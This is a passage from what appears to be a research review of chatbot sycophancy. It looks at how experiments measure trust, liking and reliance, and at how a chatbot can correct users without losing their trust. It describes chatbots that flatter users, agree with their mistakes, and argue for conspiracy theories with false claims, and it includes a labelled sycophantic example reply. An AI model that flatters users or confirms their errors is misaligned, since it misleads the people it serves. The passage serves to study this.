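Some users distrust chatbots selectively. The Reddit users who skipped the compliments still read the rest of the answer, and others kept using AI for practical tasks after they stopped confiding in it. But distrust can also be too broad. Three students in Bo and colleagues' study associated a cheerful, agreeable tone with poor answers and took it as a sign that the chatbot might be making things up, so they would have been suspicious of a friendly chatbot even when it was right.

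Research on other kinds of chatbot influence suggests that warnings can make people more careful without reducing their general trust in AI. In two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings reduced a chatbot's effect on political attitudes and beliefs by 48%. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly, with an estimated change of less than one point on a 100-point scale.

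*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similar result from 33 experiments on misinformation, in which teaching people about manipulative techniques helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. However, it also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became no better at judging what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

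These warnings may have worked better than labels about sycophancy because people more readily resist someone trying to change their mind than someone who agrees with them. The political experiments also measured trust in AI generally, so trust in the particular chatbot could have fallen further.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether warnings about sycophancy make people distrust only agreement. Everyone in the banner experiment used a sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show whether the labels would also have lowered trust in a chatbot that disagreed. To find out, researchers could warn half of the participants, then give everyone a chatbot that sometimes agrees and sometimes disagrees on questions with known answers. If the warning works selectively, warned participants should follow wrong agreement less often than unwarned participants, but follow correct disagreement just as often.

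Warnings about individual replies might help users discount one piece of advice without distrusting the next. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) proposes software that judges each reply separately and alerts the user when it finds harmful sycophancy. But the software would miss some cases, and users might take the lack of an alert as a sign that the chatbot's approval was deserved.

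## Telling liking, satisfaction, trust and reliance apart in experiments

Researchers who study sycophancy use "trust" to mean very different things, from whether a chatbot seems expert to whether people would miss it. They also compare sycophantic chatbots with very different alternatives. To compare their results, a reader needs to know what the researchers varied, what they compared it with, whether the questions had correct answers, and which outcome they measured.

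### What the researchers varied

One instruction to a chatbot usually changes several things about its replies. Sun and Wang told their adaptive chatbots to stress only the benefits of driverless cars to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, so participants got different information along with more agreement. Naveed and Fain told the objective version of their chatbot to admit uncertainty, but didn't tell the default version to do so. Hedging can make people less confident in a system whether or not it disagrees with them, so it may explain part of the difference in trust between the two versions.

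Fixed replies give researchers more control, but the replies being compared can still differ in more than one way. For the written conflicts, Cheng and colleagues used approving replies from GPT-4o, then had GPT-4o rewrite them as disapproving replies based on a human commenter's arguments. Readers therefore saw different reasons as well as different verdicts. The experiment used only four conflicts, though the main effects held after adjusting for which one people read.

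Researchers can check whether a manipulation worked by examining the chatbot's output or by asking participants what they noticed. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model count the arguments for and against each participant's leaning, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. Sun and Wang asked participants how far the chatbot had shifted toward their views. The two checks can give different results, because a chatbot could become much more one-sided without participants noticing.

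### What they compared it with

Suppose people rate their trust in an agreeable chatbot at 5.4 out of 7, in a default chatbot at 5.3, in a neutral one at 5.1 and in a disapproving one at 4.6. The apparent benefit of agreement then depends on which of the other chatbots researchers compare the agreeable one with.

| Compared with | What the difference shows | Gain in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproving chatbot | Whether people trust a chatbot more for taking their side than for opposing them | 0.8 |
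| Neutral chatbot | Whether agreement itself earns trust | 0.3 |
| Default chatbot | Whether making an existing product more agreeable would raise trust | 0.1 |
| No chatbot | Whether the conversation changes people's decisions or beliefs | Not measurable |

A "neutral" chatbot can behave in at least two ways. Sun and Wang's balanced chatbots kept presenting both sides, which someone with a firm opinion may experience as disagreement. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and coauthors, the neutral chatbot left out validating phrases but did not have to argue the other side.

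The default chatbot varies between studies because companies keep changing their models and researchers set them up differently. Naveed and Fain gave theirs no instructions in the opinion study. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote instructions meant to imitate consumer products, but also told the chatbot that it was talking to a research participant and should be concise. To test whether these two additions had made it less sycophantic, they removed each in turn. The share of supporting arguments in its first replies barely changed, from 64.3% to 62.0% and 62.3%.

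People can't rate their trust in a chatbot they haven't used, so a condition without a chatbot is useful only for measuring decisions, beliefs and confidence. It is essential for those measures because comparing two chatbots can't show whether either leaves people better off than deciding alone.

The table lists the main experiments by design.

| Experiment | What varied | Comparison | Correct answers | Main outcomes |
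|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approval of the user's conduct | Disapproval | Community verdict, in written conflicts only | Trust scale, response quality, intention to return, willingness to make amends |
| Sun and Wang | Stance adaptation and complimentary tone | Balanced stance, neutral tone | No | Cognitive and affective trust, intention to use |
| Carro | Constant agreement and praise | Default | Yes, shown to half | Trust scale, use of the chatbot's answers |
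| Naveed and Fain, opinion study | Agreement and tone | Default | No | Single ratings of trust, respect and satisfaction |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Support for the user's leaning | Default, no chatbot | In some tasks | Decisions, usefulness, enjoyment, incentivised choice of chatbot |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | Validation of political views | Disagreeable, default, unrelated topic | No | Attitude extremity, certainty, enjoyment, perceived bias |
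| Ibrahim and coauthors, three weeks | Validation | Neutral, challenging, no chatbot | No | Helpfulness, intention to follow advice, social satisfaction |
| Bo and colleagues | Affirmation of misconceptions | Corrective chatbot | Yes, with program scores | Program performance, over-reliance, single trust rating |
| Lu and Yin, first experiment | How often a model agreed, at fixed accuracy | Less frequent agreement | Yes, but hidden | Switching to the model's answer, perceived competence |

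Researchers can judge whether participants' trust or confidence is justified when a task has a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the default chatbot made people more confident that they had made the best decision, both in tasks with a correct answer and in tasks that depended on personal preference. In the tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. There is no way to tell whether it was justified in the preference tasks. It also matters whether participants see the correct answer, as the experiments on feedback showed.

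### Ratings, trust scales and choices

The simplest measure of trust is a single statement that people agree or disagree with. Naveed and Fain used one about trusting "the information and reasoning" the chatbot had provided. A participant who trusted the information but not the reasoning had no good way to answer. The statement also covered only the conversation that had just ended, so it didn't measure whether the participant would rely on the chatbot next time.

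A scale with several items reduces the effect of any one awkwardly worded item, but different trust scales cover different things. Carro chose the Trust Scale for the AI Context because it was designed for AI and needed no adaptation. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated three items, such as "I can trust B", from a 12-item scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automated systems. Cheng and colleagues used ten of the 20 items in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust.

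Sun and Wang divided trust into three parts. For cognitive trust, participants rated the chatbot on scales such as "uninformed" to "informed". For affective trust, they rated, among other things, whether they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer use the chatbot. That would be a strong feeling to have after a conversation averaging 5.8 minutes, and it describes attachment more than a willingness to depend on advice. The third part was the intention to keep using the chatbot and recommend it, which people can have because a chatbot is entertaining.

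Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the intention to return as a separate outcome, asking participants how likely they were to use the chatbot for similar questions. But participants can state an intention without having to act on it, and their answers don't show whether they plan to return for comfort or for good advice.

An incentivised choice gives people a reason to answer honestly. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to choose between the same chatbot and a different one, and carried out one such choice for 1% of them. Each participant made about six choices, so any single answer had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of taking effect, and then only for a conversation of a few minutes. The incentive was weak, but participants had nothing to gain by misreporting their preference. The choice still does not isolate trust, since people might also have asked for a different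 chatbot because they found the first one dull.

Conlon and Schwardmann also measured whether people wanted to consult a chatbot. Before each decision except the last, participants said whether they would rather discuss the current task with AI or save the conversation for a later one. They were more likely to choose the current task if it had a correct answer or was complex, and less likely if it was moral or strategic. Most sycophancy experiments assign everyone to a conversation, so they include people who would never have asked a chatbot about that subject.

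In this report, trust means accepting a risk, and none of these measures requires people to do that. The investment game that Mou and colleagues used comes closer, because students could lose the coins they entrusted to the chatbot. A similar test for sycophancy could use a new question on which the user has not given an opinion. The user would decide whether their payment should depend on the chatbot's answer or their own before seeing the chatbot's answer, so they could not choose it just because it matched theirs.

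### Reliance on a chatbot that always agrees

Researchers often measure reliance by how frequently people's final answers match the advice they received. This measure fails badly when the chatbot is sycophantic.

Suppose a user answers 100 two-option questions and gets 60 right. The user tells a chatbot each answer, the chatbot agrees every time, and the user keeps every answer. The final answers match the chatbot's on all 100 questions, so the user appears to rely on it completely. But the chatbot never changed an answer, and the user still has 60 right.

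A common alternative is the switching rate:

switching rate = switches to the chatbot's answer / disagreements with the chatbot

This excludes matches that would have happened anyway. But a chatbot that always agrees produces no disagreements, so the rate is 0/0, which is undefined.

Now suppose the same user consults an independent chatbot that is right on 80 of the 100 questions. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect this pattern:

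| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right at first | 48 | 12 |
| User wrong at first | 32 | 8 |

The user and the chatbot disagree on 44 questions. Switching to the chatbot's answer is *over-reliance* on the 12 questions the user got right, and refusing to switch is *under-reliance* on the 32 the chatbot got right. The next table compares a user who switches on half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, with one who can often tell when the chatbot is wrong.

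| | Always agrees | Independent, user switches at random | Independent, user switches selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the chatbot | 100 | 78 | 83 |
| Switching rate | Undefined | 22/44 (50%) | 27/44 (61%) |
| Over-reliance | Undefined | 6/12 (50%) | 3/12 (25%) |
| Under-reliance | Undefined | 16/32 (50%) | 8/32 (25%) |
| Final answers that are right | 60 | 70 | 81 |

Reliance measured by matching is highest for the one chatbot that had no effect on the user's answers. The selective user gets more answers right than the chatbot, which gets 80 right. You can't see this skill from the switching rate alone, because someone who switched at random on 61% of disagreements would have the same rate but get about 72 answers right.

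Some researchers define over-reliance more broadly, to include accepting wrong advice that matches one's own mistake. Bo and colleagues, for example, counted the time students spent pursuing a mistaken idea after the chatbot had confirmed it. By this definition, the user with the agreeable chatbot over-relies on it in all 40 questions they got wrong. That count is reasonable if the user would otherwise have looked further, but too high if they would have given the same answers anyway.

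Including a group without a chatbot can show whether agreement keeps people from correcting their mistakes. Suppose two groups each start with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. People without a chatbot go over their answers again and correct 10 mistakes, while people whose chatbot agrees with them feel no need to and change nothing. The first group finishes with 70 right answers and the second with 60, so agreement has reduced the number of right answers by ten even though it led nobody to switch an answer. Researchers can also ask how confident people are before and after the advice, because agreement may change their confidence while their answers stay the same.

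Numerical advice causes similar trouble. Researchers often calculate the weight people give it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone plans to invest $700, a sycophantic chatbot suggests $690, and they settle on $690, the weight of advice is 1. That normally indicates complete reliance, even though the advice moved them by only $10. If the chatbot had suggested $700, the weight would be undefined.

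Measures of use can also combine different decisions. Carro counted people as having used the chatbot only if they both asked it and followed its answer, which groups people who never asked with those who asked and disagreed.

### Measuring how sycophantic a chatbot seems

Experimenters can measure how sycophantic participants find a chatbot with the questionnaire from *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. It began as 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research. The developers cut these to 16 after 291 people used them to rate chatbot conversations, and to eight after a test on another 291 people. The eight statements cover three facets. A third sample of 295 people broadly confirmed this structure, and a three-facet model fitted their ratings significantly better than a one-facet model.

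Participants in the second and third samples read conversations in which a chatbot either agreed with and flattered the user or challenged the user's views. The table gives the correlations with trust and with social attraction (for instance, thinking the chatbot could be a friend) for both samples. For the second sample, it also gives the difference between the two kinds of conversation in standard deviations.

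| Facet | What the items describe | Difference | Correlation with trust | Correlation with social attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's view, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions | 2.17 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.05 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to get in the user's good graces | 1.85 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.20, −0.27 |
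| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation and the user | 0.46 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.31 |
| Whole scale | All eight items | 2.32 | −0.08, −0.11 | −0.02, −0.05 |

The total score is almost unrelated to trust and liking because obsequiousness and excitement are related to them in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Researchers who use the scale should therefore report the three facets separately.

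The difference between the chatbots was also large in the third sample, at 1.57 standard deviations for the whole scale. When GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models rated 838 conversations, the difference was even larger, at 4.47 to 5.09 standard deviations. But a chatbot that flatters users is easy to tell from one that challenges them, and it would be harder but more useful to tell a sycophantic chatbot from a default one.

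The scale also doesn't measure sycophancy as this report defines it, because it has no items on whether the agreement was warranted. A chatbot that rightly agrees with a user who says antibiotics won't cure a cold would score high on "uncritical agreement". The developers also dropped the items on sincerity and naturalness because those items gave inconsistent results in the statistical analysis, even though several dictionary definitions of sycophancy mention insincerity.

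The correlations with trust need similar caution because "excessive flattery" is already a criticism, and people who distrust a chatbot may be quicker to use the phrase. Comparing average trust between the two kinds of conversation would be better evidence about cause, because the researchers assigned the conversations at random. Participants were reading someone else's conversation, and flattery may be easier to notice when aimed at another person.

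### One general impression

Obsequiousness correlated negatively, and to a similar degree, with nearly every favourable judgment people made. Its correlations with trust, usefulness, enjoyment, information quality, intention to use, social attraction and task attraction (whether one could count on the chatbot to get a job done) were all between −0.18 and −0.34. Excitement's correlations with the same seven judgments were between 0.24 and 0.34. We would expect this pattern if people formed one overall impression of the chatbot and used it to answer every question, as in the halo effect described earlier.

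Suppose that how much people liked a conversation accounts for half of the variation in their ratings of trust and half of the variation in their ratings of competence. Even if the ratings have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.5. Anything that makes the conversation more pleasant will raise both, so a researcher could report separate gains in trust and perceived competence when only liking had changed.

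Statistical checks on a questionnaire only partly solve this problem. Sun and Wang's scales passed a standard test of distinctness, which means that people did not answer all of them in the same way. But a general impression could still account for most of the difference between two chatbots' ratings.

A manipulation that changes one rating but not another is stronger evidence that the two measure different things. Ibrahim and coauthors found that people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but no higher for information, so they were not just giving it better marks for everything. Naveed and Fain's results are less clear. Their objective version lost more on respect than on trust, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably, and the researchers did not report a test of whether the two losses differed.

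### What mediation analysis can and cannot show

Researchers often want to know why a chatbot's behaviour changed trust. Mediation analysis, which Sun and Wang used to study the role of authenticity, multiplies two numbers in its simplest form:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the manipulation changed authenticity ratings, and *b* is how much trust differs between people in the same condition whose authenticity ratings are one point apart. Random assignment makes *a* a causal estimate, but not *b*, because how authentic people found the chatbot was not randomly assigned.

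Suppose that authenticity has no effect on trust and that liking accounts for half of the variation in both, as in the previous example. A change in the chatbot makes people like the conversation more, which raises their ratings of authenticity and trust by 0.6 points each, so *a* is 0.6. Among people in the same condition, those who rate authenticity one point higher also rate trust 0.5 points higher on average, because they liked the conversation more. The analysis gives an indirect effect of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and wrongly attributes half of the gain in trust to authenticity.

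A larger sample would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting this error. Sun and Wang calculated their confidence intervals by resampling their data 5,000 times, which shows how much an estimate might vary by chance but not whether *b* is causal. Measuring authenticity before trust would make it less likely that trust had influenced authenticity, but liking could still influence both.

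Mediation analysis is better at casting doubt on an explanation than at confirming one. If a manipulation clearly leaves authenticity unchanged, authenticity can't explain its average effect on trust. The intervals can also contradict a paper's conclusion. Sun and Wang state that lower reactance explained part of adaptation's effect on all three trust measures. For affective trust, however, the interval for this indirect effect runs from −0.07 to 0.04, which includes zero, so the data do not show this effect.

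To test whether authenticity affects trust, researchers would have to vary it on its own. They could give everyone the same agreeable answers but show half the participants that the chatbot had recorded its answers before it received their opinions. If those participants trusted it more, that would be evidence that the source of the agreement matters, not just its pleasantness. The researchers would still need to ask how competent the chatbot seemed, because an adviser who reaches the same conclusion independently may also seem better informed.

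## Whether a chatbot can disagree and keep the user's trust

Several experiments have found that people trust a chatbot less when it disagrees with them, but the chatbots disagreed in very different ways. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment, a chatbot told users that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. A chatbot that corrects a factual error, such as the date of Napoleon's death, doesn't judge the user, so it may lose much less trust.

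### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose a user writes, "I let my car idle for ten minutes every winter morning, because otherwise the cold would ruin the engine." This is wrong for most modern cars, which need only about 30 seconds of idling before the driver sets off gently. The chatbot could disagree in at least four ways.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What the user can do with it | What it implies about the user |
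|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fact | "A modern engine warms up faster when you drive gently than when it idles." | Check it | They have one fact wrong |
| Giving a counterargument | "Idling for ten minutes every day also wastes fuel." | Weigh it against the reasons for idling | They may have overlooked something |
| Questioning an assumption | "Is your car old enough to have a carburettor?" | Find out, which may settle the matter | Very little |
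| Condemning the user | "It's selfish to make your neighbours breathe your exhaust." | Consider the neighbours | They are a selfish person |

Condemnation threatens the user's standing most and gives them the least useful information. The chatbot could make the useful point about exhaust as a counterargument, without calling anyone selfish. A factual correction can also hurt, especially if the user is a mechanic, but it concerns one belief rather than their character.

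Dismissing users seems to reduce their trust in a chatbot's competence as well as their goodwill toward it. In *CompanionSim*, Americans rated chatbots lower on likability and affective trust when replies contained what the researchers called "invalidation". They also rated these chatbots lower on cognitive trust, even though a dismissive reply can be well informed.

### A chatbot that challenges people about their relationships

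In *Does AI encourage lax thinking...?*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) tested a chatbot that challenged users' thinking. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about people's preference for agreeable AI. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model in its default form.

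People who talked to the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

The experiment shows that people like a chatbot less when it challenges them, but not that they trust it less. Lee does not list trust among its outcomes, and finding a chatbot appealing or wanting to return to it is closer to liking.

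The benefits are also uncertain. People felt they had learned more, but they may not have. Their longer replies may show that they were thinking harder, as Hall and Hart believe, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves. Lee points out that the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

The result for the default chatbot matters most to companies because it suggests that users would enjoy a company's chatbot less if it were made more challenging. Similarly, people in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and coauthors found a challenging chatbot less helpful than a sycophantic one.

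### Chatbots that always take the other side

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* measured trust in an experiment with 83 participants. Students discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The opposing chatbot disagreed openly but politely, saying things like "I understand, but I disagree, because..." and then giving an argument. Its average trust score was still almost a point lower than the balanced chatbot's on a seven-point scale.

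After talking to the opposing chatbot, 59% of participants changed their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the one that reinforced their views. Only the difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant. Participants often said that the opposing chatbot reasoned well and made them reconsider, while they described the reinforcing one as friendly and kind. People can evidently learn from a chatbot's arguments while trusting it less. But the question has no agreed answer, and moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, so we can't tell whether anyone's judgment improved.

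The loss of trust may have been reasonable. The questionnaire asked whether the chatbot's advice seemed credible and objective. A chatbot that opposes every argument regardless of its quality is no more objective than one that supports every argument. A chatbot that disagreed only when it had good reason to might have lost less trust.

The timing may also have exaggerated the loss. Participants rated the chatbot only after a second discussion, with a person instructed to disagree with them. Those who had talked to the opposing chatbot had therefore faced disagreement twice before rating it.

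A *devil's advocate* argues the other side regardless of that side's merits, but everyone knows that this is its job, so its objections aren't a judgment of the person who hears them. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate took part in group decisions. It made one junior member feel less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another junior member thought the extra effort was pointless if the group reached the same decision anyway.

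The researchers hypothesize that moderate challenge from a devil's advocate would improve a group's decisions, so members would be satisfied and keep using it, while too much challenge would overload them and make them stop. They have not tested this.

How a chatbot disagrees also affects how people respond. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* cites an experiment by Tanprasert and colleagues in which debate chatbots with a persuasive style encouraged people to reflect on their own views, while those with a combative style led people to strengthen their counterarguments.

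### Correcting beliefs that are false

Experiments on conspiracy theories can show whether disagreement improves judgment, because most of the theories are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of these theories false. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The chatbot argued either for or against the theory they had named.

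| Outcome | Chatbot argued against the theory | Chatbot argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0 to 100) | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Change in trust in generative AI (1 to 7) | +0.37 | +0.52 |
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 4.11 |
| From adversarial (−2) to collaborative (2) | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| From unbiased (−2) to biased (2) | 0.19 | 0.14 |

In one experiment, people trusted AI more after a chatbot argued against a theory they half believed. The experiment had no comparison group that talked about something else, so any interesting conversation might have had the same effect. The trust question was also about generative AI in general, so the answers don't show how much people trusted this chatbot. Still, the result is some evidence that a chatbot can contradict people without making them distrust AI.

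Trust rose slightly more when the chatbot argued for the theory, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. They found a difference of about the same size in a second experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, though it wasn't statistically significant (p = .078). If the effect is real, the chatbot that usually misled people gained more of their trust.

Participants thought the two chatbots were about equally biased. That differs from what Rathje and colleagues found with political chatbots, and participants' starting positions could explain why. They started at an average of 55 out of 100, about equally far from both chatbots, so neither chatbot contradicted a firm belief.

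In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people with much firmer beliefs. Before the conversation, the 2,193 participants in their two experiments rated their belief in a conspiracy theory they held at about 81 out of 100 on average. In the second experiment, a chatbot that argued against the theory lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a conversation about an unrelated subject.

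The researchers measured trust in AI only before the conversation, so they can't tell whether the contradiction reduced it. When they combined their data with two earlier experiments, they found that corrections were 2.1 points more effective for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the chatbot still lowered belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated conversation did.

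If this relationship is causal, losing half a point of trust by disagreeing would make a chatbot's next correction only about one point less effective. The loss would then do little damage, provided the user still read the correction.

A chatbot's record may matter more than its agreeableness. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI persuaders tried to convince people who disagreed with them. Persuaders that had been helpful on earlier questions had about eight times the odds of success on the last one, compared with those whose record was mixed. But AI persuaders did not do significantly better on the last question than on the first. Jones and colleagues think people mostly start with high trust and lose it, rather than building it up. So being right may help a chatbot keep trust when it disagrees, but only if users find out.

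### Blunt and polite corrections

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) compared three ways a chatbot can correct someone. The 158 participants imagined situations such as having high blood pressure and deciding to eat better, but then wanting fast food. The blunt chatbot said, "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke." The polite one asked whether they had considered a healthier meal. The third seemed to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, a style the researchers call "verbal leakage".

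The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Blunt | Polite | Disapproval let slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to one's freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Made people pay attention and think | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |

Cox and colleagues did not measure trust, but they found that the polite chatbot caused the least anger and seemed the most persuasive. Some people found it boring. Half-hidden disapproval caused about as much anger as a blunt command, so criticism doesn't seem to hurt less when the chatbot takes it back.

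Politeness may not explain the whole difference, because some polite replies also gave a reason, such as that a meal with vegetables could be healthier. The blunt replies told people what to do without explaining why. A fairer test would give both chatbots the same reasons.

A chatbot might also be able to speak directly without seeming to give orders. Cox and colleagues cite research by Carpenter and Pascual on direct requests that ended by reminding people they were free to refuse. These requests seemed less threatening than plain direct requests or polite ones, and more people complied with them.

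### The parts of a respectful disagreement

A chatbot could answer the driver who idles the car in any of these ways:

- *Blunt:* "That's wrong. You shouldn't idle your car for ten minutes. Drive off after 30 seconds."
- *Sycophantic:* "You clearly know how to look after a car! Ten minutes gives everything time to warm up, and most people can't be bothered."
- *Respectful:* "You're right that cold starts are hard on an engine, because cold oil flows slowly. But a modern car doesn't need ten minutes of idling, and I'd stop doing it. The engine warms up faster when you drive gently, and you can check the recommended warm-up in your owner's manual. If your car has a carburettor, or the manual says to wait longer, my answer would be different."

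The blunt reply is correct but gives the driver no reason to believe it. The sycophantic reply makes the driver more confident in a mistake. The respectful reply has four parts, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

| Part | In the reply | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the concern | Cold starts are hard on an engine | Corrections worked about as well without deliberate rapport-building; no separate test of trust |
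| Stating the disagreement plainly | A modern car doesn't need ten minutes | Had little effect on beliefs without evidence |
| Giving a checkable reason | The engine warms up faster on the road, as the manual can help confirm | Evidence had a large effect on beliefs; no separate test of whether being able to check it adds trust |
| Saying what would change the answer | A carburettor, or different advice in the manual | No direct test in these experiments |

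The best evidence comes from *Just the Facts*, because it changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how much belief fell, on average, in the first experiment.

| Version of the chatbot or conversation | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Told to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 |
| Told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
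| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. It still told people their theory was false, so stating the disagreement was not enough without evidence. The experiment could easily have missed differences of less than about 6 points between versions, so the other features may have mattered somewhat.

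Acknowledging the user's concern was probably not essential for changing beliefs. Rand told Nieman Lab that the chatbot worked just as well when the researchers told it to present the facts without trying to build rapport, though he guessed that an "outright rude" chatbot would do worse. Acknowledging the concern might still help a chatbot keep trust by showing that it understood why the user was worried. But it can't be enough, since the opposing chatbot in the experiment with 83 students began by saying that it understood.

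Stating disagreement plainly may help a chatbot keep the user's trust, even though it does little on its own to change beliefs. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which people placed more trust in chatbots with a more authoritative style. That study concerned style in general, so it doesn't show how people react when an authoritative chatbot contradicts them.

Users need to be able to check the chatbot's reason because false reasons can also persuade. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an unrestricted chatbot argue for conspiracy theories, 26.5% of its main factual claims were clearly false, yet people rated its arguments stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against the theories. When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate information in a later experiment, arguing for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against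 them still lowered it by 11.0.

Being able to check an answer should lower trust when the answer is wrong. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on research by Liao and Sundar. People were more likely to trust a chatbot with a conversational manner, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", but verification tools made them more sceptical. Similarly, a driver who checks the manual might find that the chatbot was wrong about their car.

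A chatbot could help users judge a later reversal by saying in advance what would change its answer. For example, it might tell a driver that idling is unnecessary, but that having a carburettor would matter. If the driver then reports having one, a changed answer looks like a response to evidence. If the driver only repeats that idling is necessary, the chatbot has a clear reason to keep its answer.

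A respectful reply doesn't have to be long. In *Just the Facts*, chatbots told to be brief used about half as many words with no detectable loss of effect. A single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

To find out which parts protect trust, researchers could include or omit each of the four parts independently, which would give 16 versions of the reply. Some of the corrections would have to be wrong. Otherwise, a part that made people accept any correction, right or wrong, would look like a success.

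### Whether softening hides the correction

A gentle correction may be so gentle that the user misses it. The share of mistaken users who change their minds depends on two things:

share corrected = share who notice the disagreement × share of those who accept it

Politeness can make a correction more acceptable but still leave more people mistaken if fewer of them notice it. As a hypothetical example, suppose all users notice a blunt correction, but only 30% accept it. If half notice a heavily softened correction and half of those accept it, 25% of users are corrected. If 90% notice a respectful correction and half of those accept it, 45% are corrected.

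The experiment by Cox and colleagues measured only how people reacted to the correction, so it can't settle this question. Participants had already read that they should avoid fatty and salty food, so they could recognise a suggestion to eat salad as a correction. Someone who thought burgers were fine might take the same suggestion as a meal idea rather than a correction.

A gentler chatbot can also fail to correct the user at all. The soft-sycophantic version that Naveed and Fain tested gave fewer correct answers than the default under repeated objections. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made criticism easier to accept.

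The objection is strongest against replies that soften the disagreement itself. In the respectful reply to the driver, the chatbot agrees, correctly, that cold starts are hard on an engine, but still says outright that ten minutes of idling is unnecessary. If it had said "Idling is a sensible precaution, though some drivers prefer a shorter warm-up", the driver could reasonably have concluded that it approved. Researchers could test for this by asking people, right after they read a reply, whether the chatbot thought they should carry on as before.

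### When a loss of trust is worth accepting

If disagreement improves people's judgment, a chatbot that disagrees could be more useful even if users trust it less. Suppose a user would get 70 out of 100 two-option questions right alone. A chatbot gets 90 right, makes errors unrelated to the user's, and tells the user whenever it disagrees. They disagree on 34 questions, and the chatbot is right on 27 of those. If the user switches to the chatbot's answer on a random half of the disagreements, they end up with 80 right answers.

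A more agreeable chatbot is just as accurate but voices only half of its disagreements. If the user switches at the same rate, they end up at 75.

The frank chatbot can therefore lose a good deal of trust and still be as useful. If the user becomes warier and switches on only a quarter of the disagreements, they still get 75 right, the same as with the agreeable chatbot. They also get 75 right if they keep switching half the time but consult the frank chatbot on only half the questions. If their trust falls further, they would be better off with the agreeable chatbot.

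No one knows how far trust or use would fall in practice. Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the challenging chatbot, but that doesn't show how often they would have consulted it. The calculation also assumes that people who avoid the frank chatbot rely on their own judgment. If they instead turn to a chatbot that gives them new arguments for their mistakes, they could end up worse off than if they had decided alone.

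Whether a loss of trust is desirable depends on what caused it. Users who trust a chatbot less after checking its answer and finding an error now judge it more accurately. But if they trust it less because it correctly contradicted them, their judgment of it has become worse, even if they learned something from the correction. Correcting them may still be worthwhile, but the lost trust could lead them to ignore the next correction.

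*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people less likely to believe misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it themselves. People corrected this way will need the chatbot again for the next false belief, so it matters whether they still trust it enough to ask.
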